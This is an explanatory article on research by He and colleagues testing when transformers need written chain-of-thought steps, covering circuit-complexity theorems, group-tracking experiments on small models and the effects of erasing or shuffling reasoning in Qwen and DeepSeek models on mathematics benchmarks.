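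At constant precision, the same approach gives a result that needs no unproved assumption. AC0 circuits can hardly do better than a coin flip at telling whether a long random string has an odd number of ones. In the main part of the paper, precision grows with log *n* instead, and the corresponding TC0 circuits can solve this task exactly by counting the ones.

### Combining moves with and without a chain

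He and colleagues tested the theorems on small transformers with vectors of length 512. Four-layer models that wrote down the result after every A5 move reached 100% accuracy on sequences of up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the written results, accuracy fell to 1.5% to 1.9%, about the same as guessing. The results were similar with reinforcement learning, where models trained on 32 moves had 71% to 80% accuracy with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without the content.

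Other models had to answer in one pass. During training, they received the correct result for every position, so they had as much guidance as the models with written steps. The researchers measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 90% accurate at every position:

| Layers | Moves tracked | Rounds needed to combine them in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | 3 |
| 4 | About 30 | 5 |
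| 8 | About 110 | 7 |

The first two limits hardly changed when the sequences got longer. The limit for eight layers is less certain, because 110 moves is close to the longest sequence in the comparison, 128. He and colleagues describe the results as the number of sequential steps that one pass can perform, but eight layers could handle 110 moves by combining them in pairs, which takes only seven rounds. The two- and four-layer models track more moves than one round of pairs per layer would allow, so they probably combine more than two moves at once. Across the three models, the solvable length grows with depth, as it did in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on the same problem.

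Another experiment shows that a model may not learn to do everything its depth allows. Four-layer models were trained to write only some of the intermediate results, so each token had to cover several moves. None of these shorter chains did better than guessing, even when each token covered only two moves. Since four-layer models could track about 30 moves without a chain, lack of depth can't explain this failure.

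Trained models also failed to learn shortcuts that are possible in theory. On sequences of 128 moves from the group A4 × Z5, models without a chain of thought were right only a quarter of the time, although perfect accuracy was possible. They used counting to narrow the result to four possibilities, then guessed.

### Erasing the chain on mathematics problems

In mathematics tests, He and colleagues used three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-32B. Each model first wrote its reasoning. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.60, leaving it between 0.13 and 0.33. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems.

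Shuffling the sentences in the chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 0.045, but shuffling its individual tokens was about as harmful as erasing it. The model may need only one sentence that states the answer, wherever it appears. When Qwen3-32B could read only the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems, it got 33% right, and the correct answer appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. With the first three quarters, it got 60% right, and the correct answer appeared for 68%.

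These losses show that the models rely on what they write, but not that the problems require serial computation. The Necessity theorem sets an upper limit on accuracy without the chain, and a model can fall far below that limit. In the same experiments, small models trained to write their steps fell to chance on Z60 without their chains, although the upper limit there is 1. Erasing the chain also reduced models' accuracy to about 50% at telling odd counts from even counts in strings of zeros and ones, yet 15 of 18 models trained without a chain learned to do this almost perfectly.

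The larger language models behaved the same way. On sequences of only four moves from Z60, Qwen3-32B scored 60% with its chain of thought and 1% with filler. Counting marked items in a text doesn't require a long series of steps, but replacing the chain with filler still cut the model's accuracy from 97% to 17% on the longest version. He and colleagues had expected almost no loss on these easier tasks and acknowledge that they were wrong. The models had learned to solve the tasks step by step and did not switch to a parallel method when they could no longer write out the steps.

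It is also unclear what the ceiling of a mathematics benchmark would be. The definition of a ceiling requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas MATH-500 is a fixed list of problems that a circuit could store in a table. One could define a growing family of similar problems, but nobody has determined its ceiling.

Results from stronger models suggest that a model's accuracy after its written steps are erased is a poor guide to what one forward pass can do. Without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved about twice as many competition problems as GPT-5.5, so it solved many in a single pass that GPT-5.5 could not.
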